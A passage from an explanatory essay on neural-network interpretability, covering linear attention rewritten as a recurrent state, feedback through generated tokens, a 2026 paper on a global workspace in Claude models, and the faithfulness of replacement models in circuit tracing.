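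The mechanism can also matter to someone who cares only about outputs, if the network will change. Suppose engineers continue training both networks on the input (1, 3) with a new target. This will change the weight on the hidden unit's output in the x₁-based network, where the unit is active, but not in the x₂-based network, where the unit is at zero and the weight has no effect. After one step of training, the two networks may no longer compute the same function.

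The credit assigned to inputs can still provide a clue about mechanism. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical credit although they were bonded to different neighbours. To find the cause, they had to inspect the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms. The method could reveal this fault because it affected the function the network computes.

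The axiom is therefore a good standard for methods that assign credit to inputs, but not for methods that look for circuits. Integrated gradients can serve both purposes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses them to estimate how intervening on each connection in a language model would change its output. This assigns credit to the connections of one particular network, and another network with the same outputs may have no matching connections.

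### Attention as a list and as a running state

The networks for the larger of two numbers are toys, but researchers have rewritten the main component of language models in a similar way. Most language models are *transformers*. They process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) through a series of layers, and each position in the text has its own activity at each layer. *Attention* is the operation that brings information from other positions. At each position i, a layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output of attention is an average of the values so far, weighted by how similar each key is to the current query:

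outputᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ), with j running from 1 to i.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that this sum has another form if the similarity is a product of features. Suppose that sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a query or key into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Let each value be a single number, to keep the algebra simple. The query's features are then a common factor in every term of the sum, so they can move outside it:

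outputᵢ = φ(qᵢ)·Sᵢ / φ(qᵢ)·Zᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼ and Zᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ).

Neither S nor Z depends on the query, and each new token just adds a term:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢ and Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ).

The layer can therefore discard the earlier keys and values and keep S and Z as a running state, which makes it a recurrent network. In the following example, the query at token 3 has the features (1, 2).

| Token | Key features | Value | Similarity to the query | S so far | Z so far |
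|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | (4, 8) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 10 | 3 | (14, 18) | (2, 3) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 5 | 2 | (24, 18) | (4, 3) |

The list form gives (5×4 + 3×10 + 2×5) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 60/10 = 6. The running state gives (1×24 + 2×18) / (1×4 + 2×3) = 60/10 = 6.

The two forms support different causal claims. In the list form, an experimenter can cut the connection from token 2 to token 3, which changes the output to 30/7, or about 4.29. The running-state form has no such connection. The experimenter could reset the state after token 2, but this would also erase token 1, and the output would be 5. But changing token 2's value from 10 to 20 raises the output to 9 in both forms.

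In a longer text, "token 2 influences token 9" is likewise true of both forms, but "token 2 acts directly on token 9" is true only of the list form. In the running-state form, the influence passes through the state at every token in between, so resetting the state after token 5 would block it. Unfolding the running state would not remove this difference, because it would produce a chain of copies without a direct connection from each token to every later one.

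The same trained network can use both forms. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that the list form lets a computer process all positions of a training text in parallel, while the running state makes generation much faster (up to 4,000 times for very long sequences). So a claim about direct connections could be true of a model during training but false when that model generates text.

Ordinary transformers use *softmax attention*, in which the similarity is the exponential of the product of query and key, after scaling. For single numbers q and k,

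e^(qk) = 1 + qk + (qk)²/2 + (qk)³/6 + …

Each term needs its own feature, so φ would have to produce an infinite list of features, and the running state would have to be infinitely large. Katharopoulos and colleagues say that their recurrent equations cover softmax attention in theory but that an exact version is infeasible.

More generally, a state with a fixed number of digits cannot reproduce softmax attention over arbitrarily long texts. Suppose that a thousand tokens have keys of equal length that all point in different directions. If a query points in the same direction as one of these keys and is long enough, softmax attention returns almost exactly that token's value. Anything that reproduces softmax attention must therefore keep all thousand values available, and more for a longer text.

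### Feedback through generated text

Both forms of attention pass information forward along the text. This does not settle whether a language model also has top-down flow, from later layers to earlier ones.

A transformer predicts the next token in one forward pass, during which later layers cannot affect earlier ones. For example, activity at layer 20 for the fifth token can affect layer 21 and above, at that position and later ones, but it cannot affect layer 3 at any position. But when the model generates text, software picks a token from the final layer's output and adds it to the input, and the next pass starts with that token at the first layer.

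Suppose a model computes 3 × 4 + 5 and writes the intermediate result "12" before the answer "17". Its last layers produce the 12, and its first layers take it as input on the next pass. An experimenter could replace the 12 with 13 before that pass and see whether the model then writes "18". If it does, a result from the last layers normally affects what the first layers do next.

This loop carries little information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the activity at a single position consists of thousands of numbers. Later positions can also use earlier activity directly through attention, but this passes information only from a lower layer to a higher one.

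Whether the model "has feedback" depends on what counts as the model. A network that turns a fixed text into a prediction has no feedback, but a system that also includes the software that picks tokens and the text produced so far does. Someone could instead treat the text as part of the model's surroundings, in which case writing a token would be like the eye movements that Shea does not count as top-down processing. As with Spratling's grouping of units into stages, we cannot determine where the boundary belongs by intervening on the units. Someone studying how a single word gets predicted has reason to draw the boundary around one pass through the network, while someone studying how a chatbot solves a long problem has reason to include the text.

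### A workspace without loops

The boundary matters for a claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. According to *global workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Loops between brain areas are thought to sustain the broadcast. The paper argues that Anthropic's Claude models contain something with many of the same functions, although a transformer has no loops within a forward pass. It takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

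The *Jacobian lens* is a tool that estimates, for each layer of a model, how a small change in activity would affect the words the model produces now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the layer's activity. The *J-space* is the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can account for.

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, the swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

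Not all of the paper's claims rest on interventions inside the model.

| Claim about the J-space | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| What the model reports depends on it | Swapping and injecting concepts |
| Unspoken steps of reasoning pass through it | Swapping concepts, or removing the strongest ones |
| Much routine processing does not need it | The same swaps and removals, with little effect |
| It works as a workspace only in the middle layers | Statistics of the lens at each layer |
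| It holds about 25 word directions at once | Breaking recorded activity down into directions |
| Other components read from it unusually strongly | Measurements of weights, and removal of some attention heads |

The best evidence concerns the first three rows. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in French, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The link to verbal report is partly built in, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect words. Its design doesn't guarantee the effect on unspoken reasoning or the lack of effect on the Spanish text.

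The claims about layers and capacity rely mainly on recordings, and the lens may read early layers poorly. The claim about broadcasting has mixed support. Measured from the weights, the J-space directions had about ten times the effect of random directions on the next block of units, but this does not show what happens in ordinary use. The researchers therefore also removed the one per cent of *attention heads* (the separate units that carry out attention) that seemed to relay the J-space best. The rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing randomly chosen heads did not lower it.

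None of this is evidence of top-down flow in the forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues use "top-down control" to mean that the model can follow an instruction to hold something in mind. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. The influence still ran from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones.

They acknowledge that the broadcast takes place without recurrent loops. They suggest that depth can stand in for a limited number of recurrent steps, as in unfolding, and that writing and rereading tokens might count as part of how the model uses its workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the theory's best-known neural version, respond similarly in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the lack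 of self-sustaining recurrent activity a key difference from the brain, but add that the layers and the generated tokens may partly make up for it.

Evidence on the loop through text comes from removing the strongest J-space directions, which harmed the model's answers to mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This is a reasonable reading, but altering the written steps and checking whether the answer changes accordingly would test it more directly.

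### Replacement models

Researchers often rewrite a network before tracing a whole circuit, because single units tend to respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built *replacement models* for this purpose. A transformer's layers contain attention and blocks of ordinary units. The researchers trained a substitute for these blocks, made of millions of *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular city. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the blocks in all later layers.

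Unlike the two networks that compute the larger of two numbers, the replacement only approximates the original. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

To study a single prompt, the researchers made the replacement match the original exactly. They fixed where each position attends, along with some scaling factors, and added an *error term* to each block to cover whatever the features missed. Every output then agrees with the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms add the difference. Suppose a block in the original computes x² and its replacement computes 2x. At x = 3, the original gives 9 and the replacement gives 6, so the error term is 3. If an experimenter then sets x to 4, the error term stays at 3, so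 the replacement gives 8 + 3 = 11 while the original gives 16.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the mechanisms may differ. They gave the model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When each feature could contribute only to its own layer, the circuit included a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. When features could contribute to all later layers, the chain collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but it doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features also seemed to strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model strengthens them this way, the replacement with the shorter circuit gives the right answer by a different mechanism.

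The researchers checked their circuits by intervening on the original model:

- They compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the circuit with what happened when they suppressed the first feature in the original. The rank correlation was 0.72.
- They made matching changes to the replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

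In the second check, larger sets of features reproduced the original's predictions better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects, and worse still at predicting their size. Someone choosing a replacement by its outputs alone might therefore pick one that describes the mechanism less accurately.

In much research on circuits, a circuit is *faithful* if the model still performs the task after researchers disable everything outside it. Ameisen and colleagues use *mechanistic faithfulness* for the stricter requirement that the replacement and the original respond alike to interventions. The x₂-based network shows why the first requirement is weaker. If researchers disable its hidden unit, the remaining circuit still outputs 3 for the input (1, 3) but gives the wrong answer for (3, 1).

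The same problem arises with a simpler kind of replacement in the 2026 work on the J-space. To read a layer, the Jacobian lens replaces all the later layers with a single linear step. An older tool, the *tuned lens*, does this too, but its designers train the step to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Training a substitute to match the output can therefore hide the steps a researcher wants to find. The Jacobian lens does show such steps, but the evidence that the model uses "spider" comes from swapping it with "ant" in the original network.
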